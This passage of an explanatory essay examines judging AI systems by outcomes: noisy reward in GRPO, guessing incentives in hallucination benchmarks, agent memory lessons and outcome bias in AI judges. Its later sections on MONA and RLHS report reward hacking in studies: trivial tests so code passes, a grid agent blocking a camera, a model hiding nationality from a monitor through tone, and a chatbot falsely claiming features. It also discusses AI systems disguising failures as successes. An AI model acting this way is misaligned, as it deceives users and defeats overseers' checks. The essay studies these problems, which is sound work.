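METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time the raw results suggested that AI saved time, 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR (2026) considers the data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks because the coin toss might require them to do those tasks without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours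 with AI and 20 hours without it.

This is another form of the selective labels problem, since the missing tasks are the ones where AI helps most. Suppose a developer has two tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. With AI, one takes nine hours and the other takes two, so AI cuts the total time by 45%. If the developer submits only the first task to the trial, the measured reduction is 10%.

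Other problems arose after the coin toss. One developer completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Some ran several agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so it was hard to tell how long each task took. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to give up AI. METR believes the developers were faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much faster.

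Every redesign has a drawback. Assigning whole developers to work with or without AI would stop them from choosing which tasks to submit for randomization, but it would discourage even more of the people who rely on AI from taking part. Giving everyone the same tasks would also prevent that choice, but the tasks would be less like the developers' real work.

Surveys are cheaper, but they again ask people to imagine their own counterfactual. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. The two can differ because AI leads people to do quick extra jobs they would otherwise have skipped. Someone who uses AI to build an elaborate chart in ten minutes instead of a day has saved a day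 only if they would have built it even without AI.

METR examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees, who knew about the 2025 results, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR leans towards thinking that this knowledge made their answers more accurate, but it may have made them too cautious. The survey did not measure work done without AI, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

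## What do AI systems learn when they are trained on results?

The developers in METR's trial could reconsider their estimates when they saw the measured times. But when an AI system is trained on results, a program adjusts the system's behaviour according to a score, and usually nobody reviews the decisions that produced the score. Luck that affects the score can therefore affect how the system behaves later.

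Reinforcement learning is the standard way to train on results. In a common version for language models, called group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the training program gives the model a task and has it make several attempts, say eight. It scores each attempt, often with 1 for success and 0 for failure, and compares the score with the group's average. It then adjusts the model to make above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely. The strength of the adjustment depends on the attempt's advantage:

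advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

If four of the eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.53. Each success gets an advantage of +0.94 and each failure −0.94. Everything the model did in a failed attempt becomes less likely, including any sensible steps.

A score of 0 can also come from an outage or a grading error. Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, considers a group in which all eight attempts are correct but the grader wrongly fails one. The average is then 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.354:

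Wrongly failed attempt: (0 − 0.875) / 0.354 = −2.47

Each of the other seven: (1 − 0.875) / 0.354 = +0.35

The program discourages this correct attempt 2.6 times as strongly as it would a real failure in the evenly split group, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies a lone exception. If the grader wrongly fails 10% of correct attempts, 57% of all-correct groups will contain such a false difference.

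An owner who judges an agent by one late truck makes a similar mistake, but training repeats the comparison thousands of times. Random grading errors are as likely to affect one correct attempt as another, so they largely cancel out, and the model can still learn which behaviour succeeds more often. Sakib shows that if the program doesn't divide by the standard deviation, a 10% error rate makes the average adjustment 10% smaller without changing its direction. If it does divide, errors can change the average adjustment too.

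### How much of a score is luck?

The luck share is the fraction of the variation in results that comes from chance in the environment, for one policy and one task:

luck share = variance due to the environment / total variance

Suppose a tool is down half the time, and an agent succeeds in 20% of attempts when the tool is down and 80% when it is working. The agent succeeds in 50% of attempts overall, so its score, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure, has a variance of 0.25. The two success rates each lie 0.3 from the average, so whether the tool is working accounts for 0.3² = 0.09 of that variance. The luck share is 0.09 / 0.25, or 0.36.

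Sakib measured a similar share in a simulated back office, where a small language model, Qwen3.5-2B, used tools to change addresses, cancel orders and issue refunds. Each tool call had a 25% chance of running into a fault, such as a temporary error, an outage or out-of-date data. For each of 16 tasks, Sakib drew eight sets of faults and ran the model eight times under each set. The luck share rose from between 0.33 and 0.38 before training to between 0.44 and 0.53 afterwards, possibly because the model's behaviour became more consistent while the faults stayed as frequent.

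These figures can't be used to estimate how much luck affects training elsewhere, because Sakib chose the faults so that luck would matter. The rest of the variation isn't a measure of skill alone, either. When two attempts meet the same fault and only one recovers, the formula doesn't count the difference as environmental luck.

### Giving every attempt the same luck

To remedy this, Sakib gives all eight attempts in a group the same random faults. If the first order lookup fails in one attempt, it fails in all eight, and the next group gets a new set of faults. Statisticians have long used this technique, known as common random numbers, to compare alternatives in simulations.

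With the half-broken tool, the variance of the difference between two attempts' scores is 0.50 if each attempt has its own luck and 0.32 if they share it, a reduction of 36%, which equals luck's share of the variance in scores. Shared luck makes it harder to estimate how well a model performs in general, as with the 10,000 copies that all met the same website failure. But it makes attempts easier to compare, which is what this kind of training requires.

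Shared luck also removes the false differences between correct attempts, because a grading error marks all eight attempts wrong or none of them. In Sakib's training runs with a 10% grading error rate, 56% of all-correct groups contained a false difference when each attempt had its own luck, compared with none of the 3,989 all-correct groups when the attempts shared it.

The disadvantage of sharing luck is that a single outage can make all eight attempts in a group fail, so their scores are identical and the model learns nothing from them. Under tool faults, all attempts scored the same in more than half of the groups with shared luck, compared with about 13% of the others. In Sakib's example of a choice between two actions, sharing luck makes the score comparisons 9% less variable but more than doubles the variance of the adjustment to the model.

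To test whether shared luck helps in practice, Sakib trained three pairs of models with tool faults and three pairs with grading errors. Before most of the runs, Sakib registered a standard for success. To meet it, the models with shared luck had to succeed at least 3 percentage points more often on average over training, and had to lead in every pair.

Neither set of models met that standard. Under tool faults, the differences were +5.4, −0.2 and +5.9 points. The average of 3.7 was high enough, but one pair differed in the wrong direction. Under grading errors, the average difference was only 0.3 points, with a 95% interval from −2.9 to +3.3.

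Other results were more favourable. By the end of training, the models with shared luck completed 66.8% of tasks under tool faults, against 61.8% for the others, and did better in all three pairs. They also passed a registered test of recovery from failed tool calls, with an average lead of 5.4 points, though the interval was −1.0 to +12.2. In eight saved versions of the model that Sakib examined, sharing luck reduced the variance of the adjustments by 40% to 63% under tool faults and by 21% to 30% under grading errors. But six of those versions came from the pair whose difference was −0.2, so steadier adjustments did not reliably lead to faster learning.

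The experiment used only three pairs of a small model in one simulated office, so it can't settle whether the remedy is worthwhile. It does suggest that training can tolerate a good deal of random grading error. Models whose grader wrongly failed 10% of correct attempts, independently at random, still reached 88.0% on tests without faults. Models with an accurate grader reached 89.9%, though Sakib treats them only as a rough reference.

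### Grading that rewards lucky guesses

When a scoring rule rewards lucky guesses, more training strengthens the habit of guessing. Random errors in scoring, by contrast, tend to cancel out because they don't consistently reward any behaviour.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examines tests that give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing is better than admitting ignorance whenever p is above zero. A model that guessed 1,000 strangers' birthdays would get about three right and 997 wrong, and would still outscore a model that admitted it didn't know.

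Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

A penalty for wrong answers can change the incentive. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses c points. The average score for answering is:

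p × 1 − (1 − p) × c

This is above zero only if p is greater than c / (1 + c). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, set t = c / (1 + c) and solve for c:

c = t / (1 − t)

| Confidence required, t | Penalty for a wrong answer, c | Average score for an answer that is 80% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | 0.2 |
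| 90% | 9 | −1.0 |

Kalai and colleagues list a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but their own formula gives 3.

The penalty makes guessing lose points on average over many questions. A model that guesses a birthday correctly still gets its point, just as the freight agent still gets credit when Birch happens to arrive on time. The threshold also helps only if the model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model that assigns its answers a 90% chance of being right but is right 60% of the time will answer despite a penalty of 3, and lose 0.6 points per question on average.

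Kalai and colleagues want test designers to state the threshold in the instructions, so that a model can answer more freely when the penalty for mistakes is small and more cautiously when it is large. They also want the main benchmarks to penalize mistakes, because a separate test for false statements has little influence if developers compete on tests that reward guessing.

They show that an incentive to guess exists, but don't measure how much guessing it causes. They also trace some errors to an earlier stage of training, before anyone grades the model's answers, when it learns to predict text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, they expect the resulting model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) adds that models can also give wrong answers by repeating common human misconceptions rather than guessing at random.

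Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, asks them factual questions from many fields in its AA-Omniscience test. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, instead of declining, among all those it didn't answer correctly. In the firm's late-2026 results, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate.

The test's main index adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, on a scale from −100 to 100. By the formula above, answering raises the expected score when a model's confidence is above 50%. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the test, the best models scored only slightly above 0. Since then, Gemini 4 Carbon has reached 54 and Claude Opus 5.5 48.

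Which model ranks higher depends on whether wrong answers lose points. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, answering 68% of the questions correctly, but it scored only 46 on the index, which subtracts a point for each wrong answer. It must therefore have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and declined about 10%, which gives a hallucination rate of roughly 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon answered fewer questions correctly but had a higher index score, so it must have answered far fewer wrongly, no more than about 12%. We can't tell from these figures how far each company's training rewarded guessing.

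### Lessons that carry bad luck forward

Some agents learn from results without any change to the underlying model. After a run, the agent writes a lesson to its memory, which it reads before later runs. A single unlucky result can then become a standing rule, because the lesson is not averaged over other attempts.

*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested this with 256 synthetic worlds. Each was a recurring task, such as exporting data or sending invoices, with two tools that did the same job at the same cost. A log showed each tool's record over at least 180 runs. The better tool had succeeded in 80% to 93% of its runs and the worse one in 50% to 70%.

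Nakayashiki scripted a previous run in which an agent used one of the tools, and assigned the run either a success or a temporary failure. A language model read about the run and wrote a lesson, following instructions from the memory system ReasoningBank. A fresh session of the same model then saw the log, the previous result and one item from memory, and chose which tool to call first in the next run. The item was the lesson from that run, a lesson written when the same run was given the opposite result, an irrelevant fact, or an unexplained order to use the worse tool. Eleven models gave 90,084 valid answers.

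One more failure hardly changes the case for the better tool. In a sample prompt, one tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs and the other in 145 of 240. Adding a failure lowers the better tool's success rate from 84.2% to 83.8%, still far above the other's 60.4%. Yet after a chance failure, the models often abandoned the better tool if they had read the lesson written from it. These are the shares of next runs in which they chose the worse tool:

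| Result of the previous run with the better tool | Lesson written after a failure | Lesson written after a success | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 11.6% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Succeeded | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Models switched away from the better tool 11.6% of the time when they had both a reported failure and the lesson, although the lesson contained no evidence they didn't already have. Neither the failure nor the lesson had much effect alone. Models that learned of the failure but had an irrelevant note almost always kept the better tool, and the lesson had almost no effect after a reported success.

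Some of these choices may have been reasonable. In half of the worlds, the log included a note that failures were independent one-off events, and the effect there was 4.2 percentage points. In the other half, the effect was 18.1 points, but it was reasonable to suspect that a tool that had just failed was still broken, so the smaller figure is better evidence that the models mistook luck for a sign of a tool's reliability.

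The size of the effect also varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool in the comparisons that Nakayashiki used to measure this effect. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna showed small effects of 4.7 and 3.1 points, which didn't pass all of the study's statistical tests. The other six models showed clear effects, from 10.5 points for Grok 4.7 to 35.2 for Qwen 3.8 Max.

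One lesson by Claude Opus 5.5 correctly described the failure as "expected variance". In three examples where a lesson misled a model, the lesson recommended switching to the other tool after an error. That might be sensible advice for rescuing a run in progress, but the model applied it to its first choice in the next run. ReasoningBank's instructions may encourage such advice. Writers following them must consider why a run failed and how to prevent the failure, so they have little opportunity to conclude that the agent chose well and was unlucky.

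Nakayashiki found no comparable effect after lucky successes. When the worse tool happened to work, models chose it again in 0.4% of runs with the lesson and 0.3% with an irrelevant note. The registered analysis estimated an average effect of 0.2 points, but could only rule out effects of 10 points or more. DeepSeek V4 Pro may be an exception, since it chose the worse tool in 8 of 256 worlds with the lesson and in none with the irrelevant note. The log may have prevented such an effect in most models, because it still showed that the tool that had happened to work was the less reliable one.

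### Changing how agents write lessons

Nakayashiki tested two changes to the writing instructions. One added a note asking the writer to judge whether the decision was sound given what was known beforehand, and to recommend a different action only if it wasn't. The other replaced the separate instructions for successes and failures with a single neutral set, which also told the writer to say so if nothing needed to change. The table shows how often models chose the worse tool after a chance failure of the better one:

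| Model | Original instructions | With the note on decision quality | Neutral instructions | Irrelevant note instead of a lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
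| All 11 models | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |

The note reduced harm in three of the six affected models, and the neutral instructions reduced it in five, judged by the study's registered rule. Neither clearly helped Mistral Large 4. The neutral instructions changed the wording and also added the option to change nothing, so we can't tell which change reduced harm.

Both changes might also stop an agent from learning that a tool has really broken, because an agent that dismissed the failure as bad luck would keep calling the tool. The experiment did not test this, since every failure was temporary and the better tool always remained better. Developers should test new instructions on lasting faults as well as chance failures before relying on them.

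They also can't assume that a model that ignores bad instructions will ignore a bad lesson. When told to use the worse tool without an explanation, Kimi K3 never did, and Grok 4.7 did in only 4 of 1,024 answers. Both were influenced far more by lessons they had written themselves.

The experiment tests only the effect of one lesson, read once, before a choice between two tools. A real agent might collect hundreds of lessons, some of which could correct each other, or it might lack the reliable log that these models had. Each model also read only its own lessons, so a model's score doesn't show whether it wrote bad advice or was too ready to follow it. Nakayashiki didn't test a memory item that restated the failure without giving advice. Such an item might have had some of the same effect.

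### Do AI judges share the human bias?

Developers often use language models to grade work that an ordinary program can't check. If one of these models gives the same reasoning higher marks when it happens to succeed, training on those marks will reward luck. Unlike random grading errors, this bias would not cancel out over many attempts.

Early models showed strong hindsight effects. Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, repeated two of Kneer and Skoczeń's experiments with GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2. In one, a model estimated the risk of an accident, learned whether the accident had happened, and then rated the risk again, along with the person's recklessness, negligence, blame and deserved punishment.

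A bad outcome raised all of these ratings for three of the models. Gemini Pro showed significant effects only on the two measures of risk, but it gave just 28 valid responses. The models' significant effects ranged from 1.43 to 5.97 in Cohen's d, while the largest effect among people was 0.83. The models' ratings varied only about half as much as people's, so the same gap between averages would give a d nearly twice as large. This explains part of the difference between models and people, but it is too little to explain an effect of 5.97.

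Showing both outcomes together greatly reduces the bias in people, but it had mixed results in the models. GPT-4 no longer rated risk, recklessness or negligence differently between the two outcomes, though it still assigned more blame and punishment after the bad one. The effects of the outcome remained large in Claude 2.1, and most of them grew in Llama 2.

All four models are now old. Nakayashiki cites 2026 research by Matsuura and colleagues in which language models' judgments shifted when they saw a patient's complete medical timeline, including what happened later. Telling a model to disregard later events may not be enough. In *ExAnte*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025) told models to reason as if it were an earlier date, but the models' answers often still reflected what happened afterwards. A developer who removes the outcome from a case file can therefore still get a biased judgment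 if the model learned the outcome from news coverage during training.

These experiments concern hindsight bias more than outcome bias in the strict sense. Almeida and colleagues didn't state the odds, so a model that assigned more blame after an accident may have done so because its estimate of the accident's probability had risen. Nakayashiki stated the odds and assigned the outcomes, but measured the models' next choice instead of their rating of the previous one.

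Research on AI judges has mostly studied biases other than outcome bias. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested nine biases, including preferences for longer answers, answers in a certain position and answers said to be popular. The language models from 2026 hardly changed their verdicts when two answers swapped places. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that judges were more resistant to such biases when they reasoned before giving a verdict.

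"Fallacy oversight", which means ignoring faulty reasoning because the final answer is correct, is the closest of the nine biases to outcome bias. A judge with this bias would give full marks to a student who got a sum right through two mistakes that cancelled out. But the answer to a sum doesn't depend on chance, and a correct answer is usually some evidence of good reasoning. A test of outcome bias needs a decision whose quality is already clear from the stated odds.

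Confirmation bias is also distinct from outcome bias. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave AI judges tools to check whether an agent had completed its task, then added a false note saying that an expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of the judges' correct verdicts. When it misled the two Claude judges, they had usually investigated and reached the right conclusion before deferring to the expert. The misled judges were wrong about what the outcome was, whereas a judge with outcome bias knows the outcome but gives it too much weight.

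None of these studies gave a 2026 model Baron and Hershey's test, in which students rated the same decision, with the same stated odds, after a good result and after a bad one. The test would be easy to run on a model, and in one respect cleaner than the original, because a developer can show the model each version in a fresh session, with no memory of the other.

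## When is it right to judge an AI by its results?

Hiding the result from a judge prevents outcome bias, but it also removes evidence the judge may need when the decision-maker knew a lot that the judge does not. Baron and Hershey add that results are especially useful when the decision-maker has a motive to deceive the judge. Both conditions can apply to an AI agent, which may read hundreds of documents before choosing and then write the only explanation its user sees.

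### What one failure reveals

Suppose a company lets an AI system choose its suppliers but can't see the system's reasons. A sound system's choices succeed 80% of the time, and an unsound system's choices succeed 50%. The company thinks its system is equally likely to be sound or unsound.

If 100 sound systems and 100 unsound ones each made one choice, 20 of the sound systems and 50 of the unsound ones would fail. A single failure therefore lowers the chance that the company's system is sound from 50% to 29%, because 20 of the 70 failures come from sound systems. A single success raises it from 50% to 62%, because 80 of the 130 successes come from sound systems.

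The evidence builds up over several choices. Each failure multiplies the odds that the system is sound by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, and each success multiplies them by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. If the results are independent, ten choices give:

| Successes out of ten | Chance that the system is sound |
|---|---|
| 5 | 10% |
| 6 | 30% |
| 7 | 63% |
| 8 | 87% |
| 9 | 96% |

Now suppose the company learns that the option had a 70% chance of success, and that sound and unsound systems would both have picked it. Thirty of every 100 systems of either kind would then fail, so a failure leaves the chance that the system is sound at 50%. The company learns nothing about the system from the failure, but if it was unsure of the 70%, it may learn something about the supplier that it can use next time.

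Most real cases lie between these two, because the AI offers an explanation that may or may not be honest. Suppose 95% of sound systems and 40% of unsound ones can explain a choice convincingly, and that within each group a convincing explanation doesn't make a good outcome any more or less likely. A convincing explanation then raises the chance that the system is sound from 50% to 70%, and a failure lowers it to 49%. But if unsound systems deceive well enough to convince people as often as sound ones do, the explanation provides no evidence, so the chance stays at 50% until the failure lowers it to 29%.

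In *Judgment by outcomes*, Hershey and Baron (1992) returned to the question of when it is justified to judge decisions by their outcomes. They criticised earlier research for failing to establish that people who do so are biased. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that this criticism relied on a probabilistic version of "affirming the consequent", the mistake of reasoning that if rain makes the street wet, a wet street proves that it rained. Lipshitz also argued that researchers can study how people judge by outcomes without deciding whether it is a bias. In another paper that year, Hershey and Baron asked when such judgment is "warranted".

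The reasoning in the supplier example avoids this mistake because it only changes the probability that the system is sound. The size of the change depends on how often each kind of system fails and on the starting probability. If 99% of systems on the market are sound, one failure still leaves a 97.5% chance that this one is sound. A manager who concluded from the failure that the system was probably unsound would be making the error Lipshitz had in mind, or one very close to it.

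### What weakens the evidence

Luck matters more when sound and unsound systems have similar success rates. If unsound systems succeeded 75% of the time instead of 50%, one failure would lower the chance that the system is sound only to 44%. The risk of rare disasters is even harder to judge from results, since a dangerous system can go a long time without one.

Results can also come too late. An AI that approves 1,000 five-year loans a month will have approved 60,000 before the first one reaches its end date, and the bank may have replaced the system by then. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Should We Base Moral Judgments on Intentions or Outcomes?* argues that judging by outcomes is sometimes the best way to improve performance, but recommends judging by expected value beforehand when the judge has strong prior knowledge or can't risk several rounds of trial and error. Both conditions could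 apply to an AI that controls a power grid, because engineers already know a lot about what causes blackouts and can't risk many of them to learn more.

Some decisions never produce a result that shows whether they were right. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to help human overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, expect that proving an overseer was biased will be difficult, partly because the correct answer is often hard or impossible to establish. When it can't be established, people can't use it to grade the AI either.

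The most serious problem arises when the AI can influence or disguise the results. Suppose sound systems report honestly, but unsound ones pass off 60% of their failures as successes. The company then sees unsound systems fail 20% of the time (0.5 × 0.4), exactly as often as sound ones, so it can't use the results to tell them apart. If unsound systems hide 80% of their failures, the company sees them fail only 10% of the time. A visible failure then raises the chance that the system is sound to 67%, and a company that replaced systems after visible failures would mostly be replacing sound ones.

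If an AI might have a motive to deceive, its results are therefore more valuable only if it can't also falsify them. The company needs a source the AI doesn't control, such as the customers who were waiting for the goods.

### Paying for results

A company may have good reason to tie pay to results even when it knows that a particular failure was bad luck. In 1979, the economist Bengt Holmström worked out when this is the case for an employer who cares about effort but can't observe it.

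Suppose the company hires a contractor to supervise its AI agent. Careful supervision costs the contractor £30 a job and raises the agent's success rate from 50% to 80%. The company sees only whether each job succeeds. If it pays a fixed fee, the contractor can save £30 by being careless. If it adds a bonus of b pounds for each success, a contractor who cares only about average earnings will be careful when:

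0.8 × b − 30 > 0.5 × b

This is true for any bonus above £100. With a £110 bonus, a careful contractor earns an average of £58 per job from bonuses after paying for the supervision, while a careless one earns £55. The company can therefore predict that the contractor will be careful, and infer that any failure was due to bad luck. It should still withhold the bonus when a job fails. If it paid for failures it judged to be bad luck, the contractor would get £110 either way and would have no reason to be careful.

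But the contractor's income now depends on luck, so contractors who dislike risk will want higher average pay. Holmström showed that the company should base pay on a piece of information only if it adds evidence about effort beyond what the company already observes. If the company could watch the supervision directly, it could pay for careful work and ignore the result. If it can't, it should also consider evidence that helps explain the result. The company can't learn anything about the contractor's care from a record of internet outages alone, but a failure during an outage is weaker evidence of carelessness than a failure on a normal day, so the contract should treat the two differently.

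This argument applies to the companies and people who build, sell and supervise AI systems, because they can respond to a contract. It applies to an AI system only if rewards change its behaviour, as they do in training. Marking down a finished system for a failure that everyone knows was bad luck achieves nothing.

### Blame and liability

Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made moral luck a standard problem in philosophy in the 1970s. One of Nagel's examples is a drunk driver whose car swerves onto the pavement. Most people blame the driver much more if he kills a pedestrian than if the pavement is empty, although the driving is just as bad. Nagel thought this conflicted with the principle that people deserve blame only for what they can control. But he didn't think we could solve the problem by applying the principle consistently, because luck also affects people's characters and the situations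 they face, so very little would be left to judge.

Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel a kind of regret that a bystander would not, which Williams called agent-regret, and we would think less of him if he felt nothing. This regret doesn't imply that he drove badly, so it is no reason for a reviewer to rate his driving lower. Kneer and Machery found that most people judge a lucky and an unlucky person identically when they see both cases together, which suggests that some of the difference in Nagel's example comes from seeing only one case.

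There can still be practical reasons to punish the unlucky driver more, and Baron and Hershey give two. First, it is usually hard to know what someone knew at the time, so the severity of the harm is a clue to how negligent they were. Second, even when a court does know, following the general rule may set a clearer precedent. Reducing Suffering's *Instrumental judgment and expectational consequentialism* likewise treats moral judgment as a tool for changing future behaviour. On that view, a person could consistently judge a decision faultless and still support a penalty for its result, as the company does when it withholds the contractor's bonus.

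The law can hold a company responsible for a bad result without finding that it made a bad decision. Under strict liability, a company pays for harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. Under negligence, the usual alternative, it pays only if it was careless. Strict liability is attractive for opaque AI systems because an injured person doesn't have to prove that the system's reasoning or testing was poor.

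The choice between negligence and strict liability also affects how much a company uses a risky system. Suppose each trip by a delivery robot is worth £3 to the company and nothing to anyone else, and even the most careful company causes an average of £4 of harm per trip to other people. Under a negligence rule, a careful company would pay nothing, so it would keep sending out robots that do more harm than good. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for the harm, so it would lose an average of £1 per trip and stop.

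Strict liability charges a company for the harm its AI causes without paying it for the harm its AI prevents. In Lehner and Yeo's invented screening example, AI led clinicians to find 25 extra cancers and miss 10 others. A supplier that had to pay for the 10 and received nothing for the 25 might withdraw a system that helps patients overall. A government could offset this with a subsidy based on the average benefit in a randomised trial, so nobody would need to identify the 25 patients.

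### Rewarding approved actions

When developers train an AI system, they face a similar choice between rewarding actions that look good in advance and waiting to see the consequences. Two research groups proposed opposite approaches in January 2025.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) credits Uesato and colleagues with proposing in 2022 that trainers reward the process by giving feedback on individual steps, and Lightman and colleagues with developing the idea in 2023. But even with this feedback, results still influence training if each step also gets credit for later rewards. An AI can then learn to take a harmless-looking step because it makes a later reward easier to get.

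MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", removes that credit:

Ordinary training: value of a step = its own reward + expected later rewards

MONA: value of a step = its own reward + the overseer's approval

The overseer rates each step by how useful it seems likely to be later, so the AI can learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer. The overseer gives the rating before seeing what follows, so luck in later steps can't affect it.

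Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on three tasks. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from 2024, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned one reward for valid and correct tests and another for code that passed. The researchers trained the model ten times with MONA and ten times with ordinary training. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that all had the same correct answer, so that trivial code would pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, thorough tests. With MONA, the model earned a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

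This is a clear case of an AI influencing the results that people use to judge it. Anyone who compared the two versions by their measured rewards would have chosen the one that wrote worse code.

In the second task, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it from the rewritten text alone. Farquhar and colleagues invented the applications so that the "correct" decision matched the applicant's nationality every time but their cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. After ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. In one example, the model described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, so the tone revealed the applicant's nationality. The model trained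 with MONA reached roughly the best score possible without nationality.

The third task was a simple grid game with no language model. The agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. An agent that learned from long-term rewards blocked the camera and pushed in a second box. An agent trained with MONA pushed in one box, as intended.

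Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing approval in the loan task on simulated results. After the model rewrote an application, a separate copy that was no longer learning made the loan decision, and the score for that decision served as the approval. The model again learned to hide nationality in the tone of its text. Approval has to depend on whether a step looks sensible, because even an indirect link to results can bring the problem back.

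Training with MONA loses strategies whose benefits the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues' example is "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players took it for a blunder and only later understood that it was brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. The loss would be small in work that people understand well, but large in research, where developers may want an AI for ideas that experts would have rejected.

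MONA also can't prevent cheating that takes a single step. A model could write code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers, or it could flatter an overseer into approving a bad action. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, which they thought could do only limited harm. In their experiments, language models and programmed rules gave the approval, so we don't know how well human overseers would do.

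Approval doesn't have to be perfect, though. When Farquhar and colleagues made the overseer's foresight in the grid game less accurate, the agent needed credit for some later rewards to perform well. Even with very inaccurate foresight, they found a planning horizon long enough for the agent to finish the task but too short for it to learn to block the camera.

### Rewarding simulated consequences

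Approving an AI's actions in advance fails when the AI can make a bad action look good. Many chatbots learn from ratings that people give at the end of a conversation, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A customer who asks which television to buy therefore rates the advice before taking one home. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that such ratings depend on the customer's expectations, which the chatbot can inflate.

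Their alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), delays the rating. A language model plays the customer, talks to the chatbot, decides whether to buy something, and rates the advice only after learning whether the product meets its needs. The chatbot can't improve the rating by lying about the product, because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot said.

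Liang and colleagues trained chatbots on a simulated shop, where the chatbot could see each product's features and the customer couldn't. They scored each conversation by its real value to the customer. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price among suitable products divided by the price paid, so the cheapest one scored 1. Under ordinary RLHF, the chatbot's ratings rose during training while the value to customers fell. One chatbot claimed two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, when neither did. The RLHS version said none of the televisions had it.

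Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use the finished chatbots, with half using each kind. Participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and those who had bought something could return it:

| | Trained on immediate ratings (RLHF) | Trained on ratings after simulated consequences (RLHS) |
|---|---|---|
| Rating at the end of the conversation | 3.74 | 3.69 |
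| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A shop that surveyed customers only at the end of the conversation would have seen almost no difference between the chatbots, even though customers of the RLHF chatbot would, on average, have been better off buying nothing.

These later ratings mostly don't reflect outcome bias. When the chatbot gave its advice, it usually had information about whether the television had 8K resolution. The customer who unpacks the television is learning this actor information, which is when Baron and Hershey consider results most useful. The chatbot's training also gave it an incentive to mislead.

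For some of the simulated products, however, even the chatbot's own information listed a feature as unspecified. A chatbot that honestly said so could still get a poor rating if the customer took a chance on the product and it turned out to be unsuitable. Running the simulation many times could average out some of this luck, as long as the simulated odds are accurate.

RLHS uses simulated consequences instead of real ones, so it depends on the quality of the simulation. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for decisions whose effects unfold over many stages. Shopping is an easy case because it is quick to check whether a product has a feature. A chatbot that advises on careers or medical treatment would need a simulator that can predict years of someone's life. The ratings used in training also came from a language model, Llama 3.1, and people tested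 only the finished chatbots.

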